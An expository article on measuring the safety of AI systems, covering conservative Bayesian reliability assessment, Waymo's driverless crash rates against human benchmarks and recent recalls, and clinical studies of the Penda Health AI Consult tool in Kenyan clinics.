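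The developer's history could support such a belief. If a method of development has met the requirement ten times out of ten, and we started with no view of it, our probability that it will work the next time is 11/12, which leaves an 8 percent chance that the new product falls short. This assumes that the earlier products were similar and that someone had established their success. A mathematical proof can also help, but it applies to a description of the product and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Combining all this evidence raises confidence somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. One solution is to require less of the software. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, engineers were never to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better had to have separate backups.

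### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles driven. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list post by a co-author of a later study, objects that nobody would develop a car without precautions that justify some confidence in its safety before it goes on the road. Bayes' rule can combine that confidence with the driving record, but it normally needs a complete *prior distribution*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. No assessor can justify every detail of that distribution, and when there are few or no failures, the details an assessor makes up can determine the answer.

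In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only one or two prior beliefs, then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior distribution consistent with them would give. Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied this method to RAND's problem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident, before any road testing, that a car's death rate is at most 1.09 per 10 billion miles, one hundredth of the human rate, and wants to be 95 percent confident that the car is no worse than human drivers.

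The least favourable prior consistent with this has two points. It puts the 90 percent exactly at the engineering goal, since the statement allows nothing worse. It puts the other 10 percent just above the human rate, because a much more dangerous car would soon give itself away by killing someone. The odds that the car is good enough therefore start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. Each clean mile favours the better rate slightly, and after *n* of them

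odds = 9 × e^(*n*(*H* − *G*))

where *H* is the human death rate per mile and *G* is the goal. Solving for 19 gives *n* = ln(19/9) / (*H* − *G*), or about 69 million miles. That is a quarter of RAND's figure. If the assessor starts out only 10 percent confident in the goal, the odds have to rise from 1 to 9 and the answer is 476 million miles, which is more than RAND's.

If one death occurs, the formula requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million, while the ordinary calculation requires 435 million. The assessor also has to name the lowest death rate that a car could possibly have, given that tyres and engines sometimes fail, and Zhao and colleagues use one death in 10^15 miles. The assessor's first statement allows a 90 percent chance that the car is that good. Such a car would be extremely unlikely to cause a death, so the least favourable reading of a death is that the car is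 one of the bad ones. The result also depends heavily on the lowest possible rate, which is hard to know. If it were one death in 10^12 miles, the requirement would be about 920 million miles.

The method's result is only as sound as the assessor's 90 percent confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety system, separate from the machine learning, that stops the car and that engineers can verify by conventional means. That is reasonable in principle, but being 90 percent sure of a hundredfold improvement on human drivers is a strong claim. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that expensive analyses in support of very low accident probabilities often turn out to be wrong. The method does have one safeguard against overclaiming, which is that this assessor can never use the result to claim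 a death rate better than the goal, however far the car drives without a death.

Salako and Muhammad (2026) extend the method to machine-learning classifiers in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They consider a monitor that decides whether to let a car carry out a planned manoeuvre or to intervene, and that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Until the monitor fails, the distinction between these types makes no difference to the amount of testing needed. After one failure, an assessor whose log records only that a failure occurred can regain the lost confidence with a finite number of further successes. An assessor who knows which type occurred, but has not stated how rare each type could be, can never regain it, because under the least favourable prior a good classifier cannot fail in that way. The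 first assessor's result is therefore too optimistic, even though the method is meant to be cautious. If the second assessor states a minimum probability for each type beforehand, the number of successes required becomes finite again. Developers can use the distinction only if their logs record the type of failure.

### Four assumptions

All these calculations depend on the uses being independent. Suppose a hospital group tests a model on 3,000 scans from ten scanners and finds no errors. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1 percent on the error rate. But if the model gets either every scan from a given scanner right or every one wrong, the group has in effect run only ten trials, and can conclude only that the model probably fails on fewer than 26 percent of scanners. Real cases lie between these extremes. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly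 Correlated Tests*, developed a conservative method for tests that may be correlated. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, reported that small departures from independence can change the answer significantly.

A record without failures also proves less if some failures go unnoticed. If users notice only a share *d* of failures, a clean record of *n* uses limits the rate of noticed failures to 3/*n* and the rate of all failures to 3/(*nd*). If they notice one failure in ten, the limit on all failures is ten times as high as the limit on noticed ones. This matters more for misread scans, which are easy to miss, than for road deaths, which rarely go unnoticed. Even with a complete log, it may be unclear what counts as a failure. When a monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented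 a crash or may have been a false alarm. Engineers have to simulate what the car would have done if the monitor had not braked, and the simulation can be wrong.

The last two assumptions, a stable environment and unchanging software, conflict in machine learning. The National Academies describe roads and hospitals as "open worlds", where a system will encounter new kinds of vehicle or disease even when people use it as intended. Developers have to collect data on these and retrain the system, but the existing record then belongs to an earlier version. If they leave the software unchanged, the environment still gradually becomes less like the one in which the record was collected.

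### After an update

The strictest way to treat a software change is to start counting failure-free operation again from zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that testing supports a reliability claim only if it used the same version of the software, and that every version needs some testing on the road. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason for being this strict. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be than the original. They see no way to gain high confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards.

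But starting again from zero throws away evidence. A correction to the text on a dashboard screen tells us almost nothing new about whether the car will hit someone. A company that updates its cars every month would also never reach 275 million miles on one version, and it would have a reason to put off safety repairs. Zhao and colleagues therefore let the assessor state a confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death, and the target is the same as before:

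| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The bottom row differs so much from the 69 million miles the old version needed in total because the assessor's 90 percent confidence in the engineering goal applied only to the old version. The assessor has said only that the new version is probably no worse, which is a weaker starting point. If the assessor could justify the same 90 percent for the new version directly, 69 million miles would again be enough.

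Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, let the assessor state a belief about the old and new contexts, as well as how they compare. They consider an unchanged car that has driven through a winter and now faces a summer, with difficult conditions in 9 percent of driving situations instead of 14 percent. They report that 1,000 winter situations without a failure provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off, so even a very long winter record can't fully replace summer driving. They leave software updates to future work. Those are harder because nothing shows that a retrained model is safer in the way that weather statistics can show that summer is easier.

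How much of a record still applies after an update therefore depends on what the developer changed. If a separate emergency-braking system prevents most accidents and stays the same, the car's overall accident rate may change little when the developer retrains the rest. Even then, the retrained part may make new kinds of mistakes that the braking system catches less often. Without such a backup, 99 percent confidence is hard to justify, because two models trained the same way can get the same test score and still behave differently on images from a new camera.

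Developers can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it to a few cars first and adding more as the miles without failure accumulate. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to do this for driverless cars, using conservative Bayesian inference to predict how long the fleet is likely to continue without a failure. A small fleet can reveal a fault that causes a crash every 100,000 miles before most customers have the new software. It would probably miss a fault that kills someone every 50 million miles, even though that fault would make the car about twice as deadly as a human driver.

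## Crash rates of driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis in several American cities, is the only company that publishes enough driverless mileage for calculations like these. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, but their figure assumed no deaths, and at least two people had died in crashes that involved a Waymo. We can learn much more from the injury record because it contains enough cases to analyze.

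### How the comparison works

Waymo updates its results every few months on a public web page and lets anyone download the data. The comparison needs only four numbers, the crashes and miles driven for Waymo's cars and for human drivers, but making the two groups comparable takes a lot of work.

Waymo's mileage consists of the miles its cars drove without a human driver, including those without passengers, since the cars often drive empty between rides. The crash data come from reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency responsible for car safety. Since 2021 the agency has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was running within 30 seconds of the impact. At first companies had to report any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside as it entered a car park. In June 2025 the agency raised the threshold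 for property damage to roughly the level at which human drivers have to report a crash to the police.

Many of these crashes are trivial. In 41 percent of those that Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph, and nobody knows how many such minor crashes human drivers have. Waymo therefore bases its main comparisons on crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag, which companies had to report under every version of the rule. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police databases don't list untouched vehicles either. This means crashes are counted the same way for Waymo and human drivers, but it excludes any crash in which two other cars collide while avoiding a Waymo that stopped suddenly.

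The human benchmark divides the crashes in state police records by official estimates of miles driven. It covers passenger vehicles in the same counties and excludes freeways. For this benchmark, Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100 miles. A company's records track each of its own cars, so comparing them with human crashes per mile would make a fleet of average drivers appear to crash about twice as often as average.

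NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes never reach the police. Waymo corrects for this by dividing the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. Without the correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. It makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries. It also weights the human rate by location, because its customers want rides in busy districts, which have more crashes per mile.

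Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which it considers a legal question. This is fair because the human figures also include blameless drivers. Counting this way means that Waymo's total includes crashes no driver could have prevented. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reports that in June 2026 an SUV hit a Waymo from behind at high speed as the Waymo waited at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries.

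### Results through June 2026

Waymo publishes the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, and the counts follow from those:

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The largest improvement is at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. It had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The smallest improvement is in rear-end collisions, with 88 compared with an expected 169. A driverless car can avoid hitting the car in front but has less control over whether the car behind hits it.

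The 95 percent reduction for serious injuries is based on only three crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.8 percent, which implies 58 expected crashes (55 / 0.948) and 3 observed. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run average over that distance is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. Compared with the expected 58, that is a reduction of between 85 and 99 percent. The true range is wider because this calculation treats the benchmark of 58 as exact.

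*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo staff and a collaborator, covered the first 56.7 million miles and put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at 85 percent. The figure has risen with every update since December 2025, as later releases by Waymo show:

| Data through | Miles | Serious crashes expected | Serious crashes counted | Reduction |
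|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 171 million | 38 | 3 | 92% |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 50 | 3 | 94% |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The apparent progress arises because the count of serious crashes stayed at three while the mileage grew. At the December rate, we would expect about 1.6 more by June, and the chance of none is roughly one in five. The reduction in all injury crashes, which rests on far more data, stayed at 82 percent. So there is little sign that the cars became safer in those six months, and no sign that they became less safe as the fleet expanded.

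Some recent crashes may also be missing from the count. Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. The count had already reached three by December, so it apparently excludes the Scottsdale crash of June 2026. The police may have recorded a milder injury, or their report may not have arrived. Including the crash would reduce the 95 percent figure to 93 percent.

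### An outside check

Waymo chose the methods and has an interest in the result. The strongest outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. To correct for under-reporting, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, removed the driverless crashes that a person would not have reported and left the human figures unchanged.

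The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, many of them duplicates, and reduced these to 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened on private property, happened with the automation switched off or weren't really crashes, which left 736. They read the company's description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. If no two of the three researchers agreed, all three discussed the case. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22 percent of the crashes.

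Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval 60 to 75 percent). Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. They were rear-ended 40 percent less often, though chance could explain that difference.

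The results vary more between cities. In Phoenix Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 76 percent lower, but in San Francisco it was only 35 percent lower. In Austin it was slightly higher, although this rests on two crashes. Waymo's own page, by contrast, has San Francisco as the city with its largest reduction in injury crashes, at 90 percent. The reason is mostly the human benchmark, as we can see by applying Waymo's correction for under-reporting to the human rates from Teoh and colleagues:

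| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | Teoh and colleagues | Teoh and colleagues, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.96 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 1.87 |

The two benchmarks agree almost exactly for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is 3.6 times as high for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, which includes Oakland and other places where Waymo did not then operate, while Waymo gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's choice is better in principle, since a taxi in a crowded city centre should be compared with other drivers there. But San Francisco supplies more than half of the 1,024 expected injury crashes, so this choice strongly affects the overall result. With Teoh and colleagues' lower San Francisco rate, Waymo's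 overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 71 percent instead of 82, which is still large and is a reasonable lower estimate for this source of uncertainty.

Teoh and colleagues also depended on the company, because Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, tested how much such descriptions omit. Jang had a language model read the descriptions and judge whether each crash was reportable, then compared its answers with other fields in the same federal reports. The model judged 18 percent of crashes with a deployed airbag not reportable because the description never mentioned the airbag. The figure for crashes with an injury was 7.5 percent. Teoh and colleagues avoided the most serious omissions by using the airbag field as well as the text, but an incomplete description could still have led them to dismiss some crashes.

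### Empty cars and average drivers

Driverless cars sometimes crash with nobody inside, which makes an injury less likely. About half of the Waymos in the reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty. Among crashes above a threshold of severity, Jang found that someone was hurt in 66 percent of those involving human drivers, 28 percent of those involving driverless cars, and 44 percent of those involving driverless cars with a passenger on board. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 percent of the gap between the 66 and 28 percent figures.

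Jang's figures allow a rough correction. If crashes with empty cars had injured people as often as crashes with passengers, Waymo would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, and the reduction would have been 72 percent. This is only an approximation, because empty cars may take different routes at different times. Waymo has a good reply to this. Its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82 percent. Empty cars also benefit the public, unless they add so much traffic that they cause additional crashes.

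The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone, and whether it is the right comparison depends on the decision being made. A regulator who wants to know how a growing fleet will change the number of injuries in a city should compare it with all the drivers it replaces. Someone deciding whether to ride in a Waymo or drive home sober needs a benchmark for sober drivers, but nobody has one because official mileage figures don't separate sober drivers from drunk ones. Teoh and colleagues warn that a crash rate below the human one doesn't by itself make a driverless service "safe".

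The benchmark also isn't adjusted for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, and 41 percent of Waymo's reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. This suggests that Waymo does a larger share of its driving at night. If so, an adjustment would favour Waymo, but it would require human mileage by hour, which isn't available.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Other people make these claims against the driver's insurer, so unlike the crash counts, they reflect responsibility to some extent. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites their finding that Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer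 bodily injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent against drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, so new vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage. Waymo helped conduct the study, but it would have found it hard to hide other people's claims for money.

These methods have different weaknesses, but all show a large reduction. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan crash researcher quoted in Waymo (2026), sees the consistency across cities as support for the conclusion. The exact figure of 82 percent is much less certain than the claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the drivers around them.

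### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Human drivers in the study by Teoh and colleagues were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles.

NBC Bay Area described a collision in San Francisco in January 2025 as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. The next known death was in Tempe in September 2025. According to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), an empty Waymo had slowed for a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. Another car then hit the motorcyclist and drove away. This is presumably the one serious crash that Waymo counted for Phoenix, whose service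 area includes Tempe.

If Waymo's cars were as likely as human drivers to be in fatal crashes, the chance of two or fewer such crashes would be about 6 percent, and the chance of three or fewer would be 15 percent. The record therefore points towards fewer deaths but doesn't establish it. A third fatal crash has occurred outside the period and the cities that Waymo analysed. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in Dallas in August 2026 a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. In both the Tempe and the Dallas crash, another driver seems to have been the main cause, but a fair comparison has to include them because some fatal crashes involving human drivers are also mainly caused by someone else.

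### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who came out from behind an SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The child reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) relays the company's claim that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. A car at 6 mph has about an eighth of the energy it has at 17 mph, so if Waymo's figures are right, the braking probably spared the child a much worse injury. The headline is wrong to call this the first such accident, since federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 already included a collision between a driverless Waymo and a pedestrian.

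In Waymo's statistics this is one injury crash out of 183. It barely changes the rate, and it would be wrong to conclude from it that driverless cars are dangerous to children. But the NTSB can investigate whether the car should have been doing 17 mph there at all, which the rate doesn't measure. A careful driver who sees a school, parked cars and children arriving might slow down before anyone steps out. If the software doesn't do the same, every Waymo will drive past every school in the same way, and the next child who steps out may be closer to the car.

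### School buses and closed freeways

Some hazards do not show up in crash rates because they have not yet hurt anyone. American drivers must stop when a school bus extends its stop sign and flashes its red lights, since children may be crossing. Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past buses that were showing these signals. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 and said that all its cars had had the corrected version since 17 November.

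In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for finishing the fix. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. Crash rates can't show whether the fix worked, because a car that passes a thousand stopped buses without encountering a child has the same crash rate as one that stops every time.

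Waymo also recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites, according to Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. The problem recurred, and on 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driving there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes repeated drives into active work zones and a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped all freeway rides, which it had offered in only five of its operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Waymo's account in Fortune that month was that there had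 been no injuries or collisions.

The 82 percent figure is not evidence against the freeway ban, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. The company says it has driven too few miles on them for a meaningful result. The hazard is also different on freeways than on city streets, because cars go much faster and road workers on foot rely on cones and closed ramps to keep traffic away from them.

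Waymo can update the software of its whole fleet in days, which no one can do for human drivers. But the school bus and construction incidents continued after a correction, so both recalls show that issuing a fix is not evidence that it worked. A regulator therefore has reason to ask for a count of the specific behaviour before and after each update. The count should be divided by the number of stopped school buses or closed ramps the cars encountered, rather than by miles driven. Waymo could presumably get both the incidents and the encounters from its logs.

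### Does a good average excuse a specific hazard?

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has long worked on the safety of driverless cars, argues that these cars must have a lower crash rate than human drivers, but that this is not enough. In his view, they must also avoid driving that we would call negligent in a person, they must not shift risk onto vulnerable people such as pedestrians, and their makers should fix a dangerous pattern of behaviour even when the total harm is low. We already treat human drivers this way, since someone with twenty years of clean driving still gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus.

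Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former adviser to NHTSA, argues that automation moves human error from the driver to the people who write the software, rather than removing it. This is another reason not to rely on an average, since a mistake in the software is present in every car that runs it.

A low average crash rate can hide a serious defect. At 4 million miles a week, human drivers would have about 44 serious-injury crashes a year on the streets where Waymo operates, and Waymo at its current rate would have two or three. If a defect also made Waymo's cars seriously injure five road workers a year, the fleet would still have about 84 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Few people would accept that as a reason to leave the defect unfixed, particularly since the injured workers would not be the passengers who benefited from safer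 rides.

Keeping safer cars off the road also injures people. Waymo estimates that its fleet prevents one serious-injury crash about every eight days. It also cites a RAND study whose modelling found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, he says officials should judge the technology on data from millions of miles, "not by overreactions caused by a single viral video".

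Adkins is right about how to judge the overall rate of harm, and his argument would be a strong objection to taking every Waymo off the road because of the child in Santa Monica. It is a much weaker objection to California's order, which stopped the freeway driving where the hazard had appeared but left the city service running, where the record supports a benefit. The order does some harm if Waymos are also safer than people on freeways, since some passengers will now make those trips with human drivers. Nobody can say how much until someone publishes a freeway comparison.

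A regulator can therefore use a crash rate to help decide whether a fleet should operate, and a recurring hazard to identify what its operator has to fix. The two sides really disagree only when the hazard can't be separated from the rest of the service. More miles of data won't settle that disagreement, because someone has to decide how many injuries the fleet must prevent elsewhere to justify a known danger to particular people.

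### Other roads and other companies

The record covers the streets of five metropolitan areas with little or no snow. Analysts cited by Quartz caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Atlanta provides some evidence that the results carry over to a new city of the same kind. In its first 5.4 million miles there, Waymo had 86 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. It also had no serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only 1.2 over the same distance, and would have none about 30 percent of the time.

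The miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because separating them by version would leave too few crashes in each group. Recent versions account for most of the miles because the fleet has grown so fast. The pooled rate describes the service's past performance. For each new version, the company relies on tests and a safety case before release, and it says its crash statistics are not meant to establish whether the cars are "safe enough".

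Waymo's record is not evidence about the safety of other companies' cars. Cruise, a General Motors company, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time, and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo. Both had driven only about a million miles or less, so the figures were rough. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The company took its driverless cars off the road, and NHTSA later found that it had failed to report the crash fully.

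Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware, a free driverless system that anyone can download, in simulation and on a test track. It showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Nobody was offering Autoware as a taxi, so these results don't indicate how safe commercial systems are, but they show that driverless systems may differ greatly from one another.

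Unlike driverless cars, some systems steer and brake but need a person to supervise them. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that supervising is monotonous and that drivers come to trust the car too much, as the operator in the Uber crash did.

There is no crash rate for most other driverless fleets, because American companies have to report their crashes but not their miles. Jang instead compares the mix of crashes. Across all companies, single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, and so did crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path. In serious rear-end collisions, the driverless car was usually the one in front. But a fleet could have this mix and still crash twice as often as human drivers. Teoh and colleagues want the federal government to make every company report its mileage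 by month and place, which would let anyone calculate their crash rates.

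## Clinical trials and reviews of medical AI studies

Medical researchers can often run a randomised trial, in which they decide by lot which patients get care with an AI system. Any other differences between the two groups are then due to chance, so the researchers avoid the kind of correction needed to compare Waymo with human drivers, who drive in different places and at different times. They also know how many patients are in each group, unlike people who study adverse event reports about devices. But a trial can miss rare harms, and it shows only how the system affects the outcome it measures. Both limits matter for AI Consult, a language-model tool in Kenyan clinics, which researchers have studied in several ways with results that seem to conflict.

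### One tool, four studies

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. AI Consult sends the officer's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which comments on the diagnosis and treatment. In the first version, from February 2024, officers had to click a button to get advice. The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background and gives a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a message that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. In both versions the officer makes the decision.

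| Study | Version | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penda's own audit, 2024 | First | Unsafe advice in 100 cases | None |
| Physician panel's audit, July to September 2024 | First | Harmful recommendations in 1,469 consultations | 7.8% |
| Error study, January to April 2025 | Second | Diagnostic errors in officers' notes | 16% fewer with the tool |
| Randomised trial, April to July 2025 | Second | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |

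### What counts as harmful advice

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) that Penda's own quality team rated the first 100 cases and found no harmful recommendations in the 99 that were usable. For the larger audit in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had a panel of Kenyan physicians review a random sample of consultations in which officers had asked for the tool's fullest advice. The panel found harmful recommendations in 115 of them, or 7.8 percent. If that was the true rate, Penda's team had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding none in its 99 cases. Luck therefore can't explain the difference, and the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

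"Harmful" here means that a physician who read the record thought the advice could do harm. The panel rated 78 of the 115 concerns as minor and 37 as major, and one reviewer raised 10 of the major ones. When the researchers reviewed the major cases again, they found that many were matters of judgement. The panel also found safety concerns in 37 percent of the notes that officers wrote before they consulted the tool, and the 7.8 percent means little without that comparison.

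Harmful advice appeared in the officers' final notes in 67 of the 115 cases, or 58 percent. By contrast, the tool helped officers reduce a risk in only 118 of the 547 cases where their own notes had contained one, or 22 percent. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. Part of this gap may come from how the panel counted. Most of the major concerns were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer follows advice like that by changing nothing, whereas following good advice takes extra work. False reassurance is still dangerous, but it needs a different remedy from advice that leads officers into new mistakes.

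Follow-up reviews found no patient injured by the harmful advice. By the rule of three, 67 cases without an injury are compatible with an injury rate of up to about 4 percent among patients whose officers followed such advice. At 4 percent, there would be about 2 injuries per 1,000 consultations with the tool.

### Fewer errors on paper

For the error study, Penda gave the second version of the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers at 15 clinics. Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 of the study's 39,849 visits, chosen at random. The 16 percent reduction in diagnostic errors comes only from the rated visits in the last seven weeks. The published figures imply roughly 29 diagnostic errors per 100 visits with the tool and 35 without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction runs from 7 to 24 percent. In the first month, before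 Penda began coaching officers to act on the alerts, the reduction was 6 percent and could have been due to chance.

Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement on diagnosis was 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This disagreement doesn't count strongly against the finding, because random disagreement between raters who don't know which group a visit belongs to usually hides a difference instead of creating one.

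A more serious problem is that the physicians saw the notes but not the patients. The tool alerted officers to missing details, and by the end their notes averaged about 600 characters, compared with 490 for officers without it. An officer who asked a patient the right questions but didn't write down the answers would get a lower rating than one who recorded them. Better record-keeping could therefore account for some of the 16 percent. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

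Korom and colleagues had data from phone calls with patients eight days after the visit. Of those who answered, 3.8 percent in the group with the tool and 4.3 percent in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. About 60 percent of patients had no recorded answer. Patients' behaviour is also an unreliable guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who had not (8 percent compared with 12), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

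### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) counted treatment failures over 14 days. A treatment failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered an adverse event such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know which group each patient was in judged each reported event.

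The trial randomised 103 officers instead of the 9,691 patients, because an officer who had learned something from the tool would still know it when seeing the next patient. Researchers call this a *cluster-randomised* trial because each officer's patients form a cluster.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool and 94 of 4,654 without it. But after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent *lower* with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The reversal is possible because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. The next table uses the real numbers of patients at two of them, with invented numbers of failures:

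| Clinic | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 16 of 401 (4.0%) | 33 of 1,088 (3.0%) |
| Pipeline | 9 of 585 (1.5%) | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| Both | 25 of 986 (2.5%) | 34 of 1,178 (2.9%) |

In this example the tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients went to the clinic where treatment fails more often. Something similar probably happened in the trial. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent results, because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. The interval for the adjusted odds ratio includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish a benefit. It also gives no reason to think the tool made treatment fail more often, despite the raw percentages.

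### How all the results can be true

The studies counted events at different points between the tool's advice and the patient's health. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, use the panel's audit and the trial to argue that researchers should distinguish between what a system recommends, what clinicians do about it, and what happens to patients.

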